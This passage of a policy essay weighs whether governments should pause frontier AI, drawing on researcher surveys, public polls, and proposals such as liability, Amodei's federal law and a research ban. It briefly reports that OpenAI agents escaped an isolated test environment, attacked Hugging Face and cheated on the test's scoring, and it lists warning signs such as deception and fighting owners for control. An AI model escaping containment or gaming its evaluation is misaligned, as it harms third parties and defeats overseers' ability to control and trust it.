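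Researchers have surveyed experts about the initial risk, but the amount by which a year of delay would reduce it is far less certain, because that depends on what people do with the year and whether others continue regardless. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 19 should want the delay even if they care only about people now alive, but someone who thinks it would cut the risk only to 19.9 per cent should want it only if they also care about people not yet born.

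## How widely is the danger acknowledged, and does agreement justify a pause?

Many of the people who develop AI think it could kill everyone, and supporters of a pause often point this out. But these developers disagree about how likely that is, and even more about what governments should do.

### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, well before the accidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

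The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Disempowerment would include people surviving but permanently losing control of what happens to them, so someone who answered 10 per cent may consider extinction much less likely.

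The answers varied widely. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a newsletter post, gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 per cent. At least three-quarters of respondents therefore put the chance at 1 per cent or more, which is already alarming, so the post goes a little too far when it concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One reader of the post replied that a 2 per cent risk of extinction and a 17 per cent risk call for much the same policy. But if only people now alive count, a one-year delay would have to remove more than a third of a 2 per cent risk to be worthwhile, whereas removing less than a twentieth of a 17 per cent risk would be enough.

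The low response rate is a serious weakness. A commenter on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey. At the extreme, if everyone who ignored the latest survey would have put the risk below 10 per cent, the share who put it at 10 per cent or more would fall from about half to one in twenty. The bias is surely much smaller, partly because AI Impacts reveals little about the questions beforehand, but nobody can measure it. The sample probably also contains too few employees of frontier companies, because those companies now publish less of their research.

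The wording of a question also affects the answers. Respondents thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Those dates ought to be much closer together. Portfolio also describes a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. This suggests that many researchers don't think about the subject until somebody asks, although a researcher can believe in a 10 per cent risk of disaster and still worry more about something else.

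Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Agreement on a round number can spread by imitation. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with far less variation than among researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, so their answers do not confirm the human estimates.

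### How agreement narrows

The same AI Impacts survey shows how support falls as the claim gets closer to a recommendation.

| What researchers said in December 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI making false information easier to spread is a substantial or extreme concern | 83% |
| The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 1% | At least 75% |
| The chance is at least 10% | 51% |
| The chance is at least 25% | 26% |
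| Slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic | 34% |
| Much slower progress would make them most optimistic | 9% |

Another 34 per cent preferred faster progress, and 29 per cent preferred the current pace. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was among the 51 per cent who saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster, that leaves 17 per cent of researchers who saw this risk and did not want to slow down. They may have expected great benefits, or doubted that extra time would help. Safety research had much wider support than delay, with 72 per cent wanting more of it.

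Even the 34 per cent did not endorse a law. In the 2023 version of the survey, respondents to the question about pace had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so their answers did not take into account the problem of rivals, which is the main reason to doubt that a law would work.

Opinion may have moved since then. In October 2026 the technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had contributed to AI research, and almost 40 per cent wanted to slow frontier development, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Even if the sample was random, the margin of error with so few respondents is about 10 points.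 Nearly half also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

### What people have signed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the company leaders who also signed. The statement proposed no remedy, so people with opposite views on a pause could easily sign it.

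In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The prohibition amounts to a pause with two conditions for ending it, but the statement included no way to measure consensus. If researchers continued to disagree about the risk as much as they did in the AI Impacts survey, the pause could last a very long time.

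People who see the same danger also make different choices about their own work. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, interviewed current and former employees of three leading companies in 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, but stays because he believes his work directly reduces it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees largely through its own contacts, and many worked on safety, so their views are a poor guide to what most employees think.

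### What the public wants

A large majority of Americans want more caution. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Beliefs about extinction are harder to measure, because the answers depend on how the question is worded. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent considered it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll from a year later in which 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of extinction and 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers.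 These figures do not show that people became less afraid, because "somewhat likely" is a weaker phrase than "high risk".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. Most think the United States has to develop it faster than China, and many of them also want to slow it down. Those wishes conflict unless China slows down too or the United States has enough of a lead to give some up. But NDTV reports that in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger rules, 65 per cent of respondents wanted American companies to moderate their pace even without an agreement with China.

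Voters agree much less about who should oversee AI than about developing it carefully. In a December 2025 poll, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully over advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. They were divided over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee it, and none of the three got more than 28 per cent.

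Krueger claims that voters in the 2026 midterm elections wanted a pause on AI itself, not only on building data centres. He points out that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and that Greg Abbott lost the governorship of Texas to a candidate who campaigned for an immediate moratorium on building them. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, without caring whether it runs AI. Polls are better evidence for his claim, and he says they show that most Americans would support American companies pausing unilaterally until Congress acts. Even so, supporting a pause until Congress passes a law is not the same as supporting the indefinite, international moratorium that Krueger wants.

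### From danger to a pause

A person who concludes from all this that governments should impose a pause needs several premises:

- D1. Continuing to develop frontier AI carries a substantial risk of extinction or something comparable.
- D2. A pause is feasible, because enough developers would obey it.
- D3. The pause would lower the risk.
- D4. The reduction would be worth the benefits lost and the powers governments would gain.
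- D5. No less costly measure would lower the risk as much.
- D6. So governments should impose a pause.

The statements and most of the survey questions bear only on D1. The question about pace bears a little on D3 and D4. AI researchers know things that help in judging whether a year of safety work would be useful. But D2 depends on diplomacy and policing, and D4 depends partly on how much people value future generations, and expertise in training neural networks gives researchers no special authority on those matters.

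In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things continued as usual. With pragmatic safeguards, the number fell to five. The experts evidently thought that measures short of a pause could do a lot of good. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Safeguards against disasters on this scale may do little about a superintelligence that nobody can control, and dangerous capabilities were among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent.

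Disagreement about D1 does not defeat the argument either. One reader of *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* noted that some forecasters probably give low estimates of the risk because they expect governments to restrict AI. Citing those estimates as a reason not to restrict it would be circular, because they already assume the restrictions.

Agreement among researchers may matter more for D2 than for D1, because researchers are more likely to obey a rule they believe in, as the biologists at Asilomar did. But AI researchers can agree that the danger deserves attention without committing themselves to any particular rule.

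### The case for waiting

Some prominent researchers reject D1. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that worrying about extinction is premature. In 2023 he said the debate should wait until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. If he is right about language models, a pause on training them would delay useful products without preventing the danger. His view is less reassuring about other methods, including the ones he is trying to develop.

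Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to rely on them all take time, and hospitals and power companies adopt unproven systems slowly because mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to leave time to find and correct faults. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They recommend reducing uncertainty about AI's effects and making society more resilient to failures, rather than restricting who can build it.

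This view does not depend on AI progress stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who accepted it because they were disappointed by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, may not have understood it. The view also does not oppose all regulation. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

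The events of July 2026 fit their view less well. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Smartmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. The attack happened even though no hospital or power company had adopted these agents, so slow adoption gave no protection against it. But the damage was limited, outside experts investigated and OpenAI strengthened its defences, which is roughly how a resilient society should respond.

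The economist John Cochrane argues that regulation should follow observed harm. He says that nobody foresaw the main social consequences of the printing press or the internet, and that officials who try to foresee those of AI will lack the necessary information and may end up serving the companies they regulate. He would rather rely on competition and deal with problems as they appear. This is a good argument against detailed rules based on guesses about jobs or democracy, but a weaker one against a simple halt, which requires less technical judgment from officials. Someone with Cochrane's low opinion of regulators might even prefer a halt over a licensing system.

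Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wants to wait before regulating AI, even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent in a 2025 interview with Wiblin. He fears that early rules would shape everything that comes after. For example, a law based on training compute might suit today's models but make little sense for systems that keep learning while people use them. Rules could also weaken open-source AI, which Ball thinks might be needed to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful.

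Ball allows exceptions. He supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protection because they would help in almost any future, and he favours specific defences against biological and cyber attacks. He opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 but supported its successor a year later, after new models had impressed him. Unlike some who recommend waiting, he has shown that he will change his mind as evidence arrives.

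Ball would combine several imperfect defences against biological attacks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring for outbreaks. If each of three defences stopped 95 per cent of attacks and they failed independently, only one attack in 8,000 would get through. But an intelligent opponent would look for a way past all three, so their failures would not be independent. This is a problem with human terrorists and would be a much bigger one with a superintelligence.

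### When waiting leaves no second chance

Waiting, like More's "learning by acting", works only for harms that people can survive and correct. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

A smaller accident might come first and prompt governments to act. Let $r$ be the chance of an irreversible disaster if nobody restricts AI, $w$ the chance that a survivable accident would precede it, and $a$ the chance that governments would then respond well enough to prevent it. A policy of waiting leaves a risk of

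$$r(1-wa).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $r$ is 10 per cent and $w$ is 80 per cent. Waiting then leaves a risk of 2 per cent if governments always respond well, but 6 per cent if they do so only half the time. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably such an accident. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and the White House obtained a voluntary accord. Ball could reply that a small accident deserves a small response, but anyone who relies on waiting should say in advance what kind of accident would justify a larger response.

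Ball also worries that the wrong rules could lock society into a bad arrangement that people cannot undo. But people would survive a bad law and could repeal it, even if that took as long as the FDA took to revoke its strep A rule. His worry is therefore a better argument against permanent institutions than against a temporary pause. Ball concedes that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and that government is best placed to address these risks.

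### Do companies warn of danger to shut out competitors?

Critics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger. A frightened government might require licences that only rich companies could afford, and a product powerful enough to end the world sounds impressive to investors. Andrew Ng has accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models.

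Good evidence for this suspicion would be internal messages in which executives dismissed the danger, or a pattern of companies supporting rules that bind smaller rivals while opposing rules that bind themselves. There is some evidence of such a pattern. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had publicly called for regulation while lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, observed that OpenAI usually asked for rules on future or very powerful models, which left out the products it was already selling.

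Executives may also understate their fears in public. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, says he has heard people who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He insists that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times. Coxon is only one witness, but commercial motives do not explain many of the other warnings well either. Joy and Yudkowsky issued theirs long before anyone had a frontier model to sell, and AI Impacts draws most of its respondents from outside the leading companies.

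Even a selfish warning can be true. A tobacco company would have an obvious motive to warn people that a rival's cigarettes were contaminated, but they might still be contaminated. The motive does make the warning weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. If a company would warn people 80 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 60 per cent of the time when it wasn't, its warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 13 per cent. If a scientist with nothing to gain would warn people 80 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 20 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the scientist's warning should raise the estimate to about 31 per cent. A listener who distrusts the company should therefore mostly ignore its opinion and look at the evidence it offers, such as test results that outsiders can check.

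A company's motives matter more when it proposes a particular rule. A licence that only established companies can afford would protect them from competition. A halt to all frontier training would hurt the leading companies more than a licence would, but it could also protect them if they kept selling their existing models while newcomers were forbidden to train equally good ones. A government can accept a company's warning and still reject the law the company recommends.

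People who dismiss the danger have motives too. Andreessen invests in technology companies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* carried an advertisement for Mechanize, the start-up that says bans only delay the inevitable, but the advertisement doesn't make the survey figures in the piece less accurate.

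## Which restrictions can be reconciled with pro-technology principles?

Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous still has to choose between very different rules. Kurzweil liked technology as much as More did, but he was willing to forbid certain machines. When Altman called for limits on superintelligence, he admitted that the position did not come naturally to him, and wrote that he loved technological acceleration "but I love people more", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Most of a technophile's objections are to particular features of a restriction, such as its breadth or permanence, so some designs avoid them much better than others.

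### Five tests

The objections of Kurzweil, More and Hanson suggest five questions to ask about any restriction:

- Is the target narrow? Kurzweil objected to stopping nanotechnology because it consisted of many projects with different aims.
- Is there a concrete danger? Hanson wants specific reasons to expect an unusually bad outcome, and More's proactionary principle requires both significant probability and severity.
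- Does the rule bind reckless developers as well as careful ones? More thought that disarming only the responsible was worse than doing nothing.
- Do people keep the technology's benefits? The case for speed rests on the patients and poor people whom a delay would harm.
- Does the restriction end on stated conditions? Hanson expects a committee with the power to block a change to go on blocking it.

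These tests can conflict. Developers can often get round a narrow rule by using a different design, so a rule may have to be broader to bind reckless developers. If a government waits until a danger is concrete, it may act too late. A restriction could also pass all five tests and still do little about the danger, which is why people who worry about extinction reject some of the restrictions that technophiles find easiest to accept.

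### Giving up a design but keeping the field

Kurzweil took his main example of fine-grained relinquishment from the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded. The institute proposed a guideline that researchers not build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil also suggested banning self-copying machines that carry their own instructions for copying. Each machine would instead have to get those instructions from a secure central server, a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the Broadcast Architecture. The operator could stop the copying by switching off the broadcast, and a machine that escaped beyond its range couldn't copy itself.

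This restriction is narrow. It would be permanent, but a technophile would hardly miss what it forbids, because the machines could still do useful work. Its weakness is that a terrorist would ignore a professional guideline. Kurzweil also agreed with a passage by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which says that the good and bad parts of modern technology depend on one another. That view is consistent with the guideline, which forbids a design but not the underlying knowledge. The knowledge needed to break the guideline would therefore keep spreading.

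Kurzweil conceded that the Broadcast Architecture is impossible in biology, where every organism carries its own code. An AI model is more like an organism, because anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of the weights can run it. A company gets some of the Broadcast Architecture's protection by keeping the weights on its own servers and running the model there for customers, until somebody steals the weights or the model copies itself elsewhere. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder.

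In January 2025 Buterin proposed something closer to Merkle's design. Industrial AI chips, though not consumer ones, would stop working unless they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. Each signature would work for all the chips or for none, so officials could not shut down one company and leave its rival running. Officials could withhold signatures to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time. If nobody could tamper with the chips, this would restrict reckless developers as well as careful ones. But it is a broad measure that would also interrupt ordinary AI services, and Buterin would use it only if milder measures seemed too weak.

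### Speeding up defences

Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive first. Suppose a dangerous technology is 6 years away and the defence against it is 10 years away, which leaves people exposed for 4 years. If a government slowed all research to two-thirds of its present speed, the danger would arrive after 9 years and the defence after 15, so people would be exposed for 6 years. Delaying only the dangerous technology by 4 years would close the gap, as would speeding up work on the defence by two-thirds.

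Buterin's version, in his 2023 essay, is d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants more work on protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and false information. Examples include better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software mathematically proved to be free of certain faults. He also argues that places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, tend to be freer because their people have less need of a powerful protector.

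Supporters of technology can back the accelerating half of this programme without compromising their principles, since it forbids nothing. The slowing half is still a restriction and must pass the same tests as any other. Slowing AI could also help the defenders by allowing time for precautions such as better security around biological laboratories (Noahpinion, *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*).

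However, offence and defence are often hard to separate. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding them. An attacker could use the same ability to break in. Developing this ability faster helps defenders only if they get it first and repair their systems quickly.

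It's also unclear what could defend against a hostile superintelligence. Vaccines and secure software would make an attack harder, but a much more intelligent opponent might find a method nobody had prepared for. Buterin recognises this problem and suggests that people might eventually keep up with machines by connecting their brains to them. That solution is very pro-technology, but nobody knows whether it would be ready in time.

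### Making developers pay for harm

Liability lets people build what they like but makes them pay for any damage they cause. It suits a technophile who thinks people are bad at predicting harm, because only the developer, whose money is at stake, has to predict it correctly.

Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, is willing to use liability "to modestly deter the worse scenarios". The insurance he proposes there is against job loss, which is different from making developers insure against disasters. In 2023 he suggested a more specific rule for accidents that resemble the start of a loss of control. The developer would owe damages of

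$$D=(M+H)F^N,$$

where $H$ is the harm to the victims, $M$ is a fixed amount, $F$ is a multiplier greater than 1, and $N$ is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception and fighting the owner for control. If the harm is $9 million, $M$ is $1 million and $F$ is 2, an accident with five signs would cost the developer $320 million. Hanson would make this liability strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Amodei, in a passage that thezvi quotes, prefers liability for companies that "fail to exercise reasonable care". He adds that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued, and that liability alone isn't enough.

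Liability isn't enough, partly because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

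Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap. An insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge about $10 billion for this release, and less if the company made it safer. But the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, held a combined capital of less than $1 trillion in 2025. The United States had the same problem with nuclear power. Reactor owners have to buy insurance, but a 1957 law caps what they owe after an accident.

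Extra damages for near misses, like those in Hanson's formula, can also help. If there are 50 lesser accidents for every $10 trillion disaster, a court could charge $200 billion for each lesser accident, which a trillion-dollar company could pay. No such charge would work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue and the damage, at $10 million per life, would be $82 quadrillion.

### A law that could stop a model before training

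In June 2026 Amodei compared AI to aeroplanes, cars and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wanted the government to require technical tests of frontier models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aeroplanes. In the essay he published on 30 November, he went further and set out five principles for a binding federal law.

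A company would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would test for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at banks. The company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors. An agency would also set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without adequate safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. UA.News notes that Amodei prefers this last rule to a cap on the computing power a company can use.

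The whole plan depends on tests, and its biggest weakness is that AI tests are much less reliable than aircraft tests. Engineers understand why wings break, but Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that judging models one at a time will therefore fail. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

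The other safeguards also depend on enforcement. The blogger thezvi supports required risk reports but doubts that any wording of the requirement could stop a determined company from gaming it. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another for its own use. He also says that companies have not given their evaluators full access, partly to protect trade secrets. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier, voluntary version, arguing that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. A legal power to stop training would answer much of that objection.

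How narrow the law is depends on its compute threshold. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a critic who says that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP. The same critic puts today's frontier at about $10^{27}$ and the threshold in California and New York at $10^{26}$. With chips that sustain $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about $14 million and $10^{27}$ about $1.4 billion. A threshold of $10^{25}$ would therefore cover many companies that Amodei says he doesn't want to burden, although it would also stay effective for longer as training methods improve.

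Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for doubt. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's proposed framework. But Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, replied to Amodei's essay on X that the company had so far supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. A lobbyist later promised to revise the draft. Amodei's essay is a much better guide to what he says he wants than to what Congress might pass with Anthropic's support.

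### The 14-day wait

Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve its successors, though safety researchers can use the model meanwhile. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends requiring by law, though he says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

The effect of making a company wait before it uses a new model for research depends on how much the model speeds up that research. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to develop with the new model's help, and the older model is half as useful. In a 14-day wait, the company does 7 days' worth of work with the older model, so it loses 7 days, or about 6 per cent of the development time. With a 90-day wait, it loses 45 days. If the next model took only 30 days, a 14-day wait would still delay it by 7 days,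 but that would be nearly a quarter of the cycle. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, which is reasonable because the wait matters more as AI speeds up its own development.

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety organisation CivAI, thinks that even 60 to 90 days is too short, and that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". If the newest model became ten times as useful as the last one, new generations could arrive much faster than they do today, even with the wait. The wait also ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, so it only weakly passes the test on ending.

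### Limits that rise with safety

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, argues for both building and limiting AI on the grounds that AI should give people more power over their lives. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, which would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that shares human values could escape human control if nobody understood what it was doing.

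To cross each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with monitorability, which means that people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the $n$ pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, its perplexity is

$$(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{-1/n}.$$

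A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower scores.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into pieces differently. If two models each give a passage a total probability of $2^{-400}$, the one that divides it into 100 pieces has a perplexity of 16, and the one that divides it into 200 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, even fairly small language models, which were obviously not superintelligent, predicted the next piece of text better than people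 did.

The proposal appeals to technophiles because it allows progress to continue and sets out the conditions for raising each limit. But it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so it would not bind a reckless developer. OpenAI had already gone further in June 2026, when Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports.

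### Stopping the largest runs, or the research itself

Dan Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules. According to Constantin, he told the DealBook panel that companies had blocked such rules for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. The indefinite pause he proposes on the largest training runs would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. During the pause, companies could make the models they already sell more reliable and help repair weaknesses in important infrastructure.

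Exempting narrow systems makes sense because they are more predictable. *Keep the Future Human* points out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only to predict text accurately, but it acquired many abilities that nobody had intended. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as narrow. A company might call a model for writing software narrow, even though skill in software engineering would help build better AI. The exemption would be harder to abuse if it depended on a model's abilities rather than on the product its owner plans to sell.

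Hendrycks also says that most frontier AI companies assign hardly anyone to healthcare because they earn their money from coding. If he is right, a pause on the largest training runs would delay fewer cures than companies suggest when they talk about medicine. But doctors and biologists can use general-purpose models, so the number of employees working on healthcare understates the medical benefits.

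Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and forbid research into more efficient general AI algorithms. *Why a research ban?* says nobody knows whether it would take one more breakthrough or five before AI could build a more intelligent successor. This uncertainty makes them unwilling to wait. If every number from one to five is equally likely, the next breakthrough has a one in five chance of being the decisive one. If the first three prove safe, the fourth has a one in two chance, although people might by then have become more confident that breakthroughs are harmless.

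Yudkowsky and Soares want police to pursue secret networks of AI researchers as seriously as they would pursue anyone enriching uranium in a garage. This proposal addresses More's worry about reckless people more directly than the milder designs do, but only if nearly every government cooperates. It also restricts knowledge, which Joy wanted to limit and Kurzweil wanted to keep open. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest elsewhere that the ban could last until people had made themselves intelligent enough to solve the problem of controlling AI. OpenAI would likewise let its limits rise as human abilities grow, but nobody could say when either change would happen.

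### How the designs compare

| Design | Narrow target | Concrete danger | Binds the reckless | Keeps the benefits | Ends on stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No, but it costs little |
| Defensive acceleration (d/acc) | Yes | Yes | Forbids nothing | Yes | Forbids nothing |
| Liability and insurance | Yes | Yes | Only those who can pay | Mostly | No, but people may build |
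| Amodei's law | Depends on the threshold | Partly | Within the United States | Mostly | Each block can end; the law continues |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Ends on a date |
| OpenAI's limits | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly | Rises when safeguards are adequate |
| Hendrycks's pause | Partly | Partly | Wherever governments adopt it | Present ones, and narrow AI | No date |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's research ban | No | Partly | If nearly all governments join | Mainly present ones | No date |

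People who agree about how these designs work could still dispute several entries. The 2026 proposals all get "partly" for concrete danger because AI agents have already escaped their developers' test environments, but nobody has seen a system that could kill everyone. Hanson would probably call that rating too generous, and Yudkowsky would say that such a danger becomes fully concrete only when it is too late.

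The entry for Hendrycks's target is "partly" because his pause would affect only a few companies and training runs, but those runs produce the general-purpose models that much other work depends on. Whether the pause keeps the benefits of AI depends on what a person counts as a benefit. Someone who counts today's chatbots and scientific tools would see little loss at first, but Barnett, who expects future AI to account for nearly all economic growth, would say the pause gives up most of what matters.

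Amodei's law would bind every American frontier company, including those that care least about safety. It would not bind Chinese companies, and the state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air. More's objection therefore still applies abroad, although his essay was about people who answer to no government, whereas Chinese companies answer to a strict one.

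### Too weak, or a first step to permanent control?

Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will find most of these designs inadequate, because delaying a fatal system by 14 days or insuring it does not make it less fatal. Common Dreams quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. The bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. A technophile could accept the pause, because it has a stated end, and reject the permanent ban.

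Technophiles have the opposite worry, that a mild rule will become stricter. For example, the agency could lengthen Amodei's waiting period substantially without a new law. If it extended the period from 60 days to 600, companies might still train new models but could do little with them to improve AI. Officials who can block a model for lacking safeguards can also keep requiring stronger ones. Hanson calls the powers needed for a global pause "scary huge".

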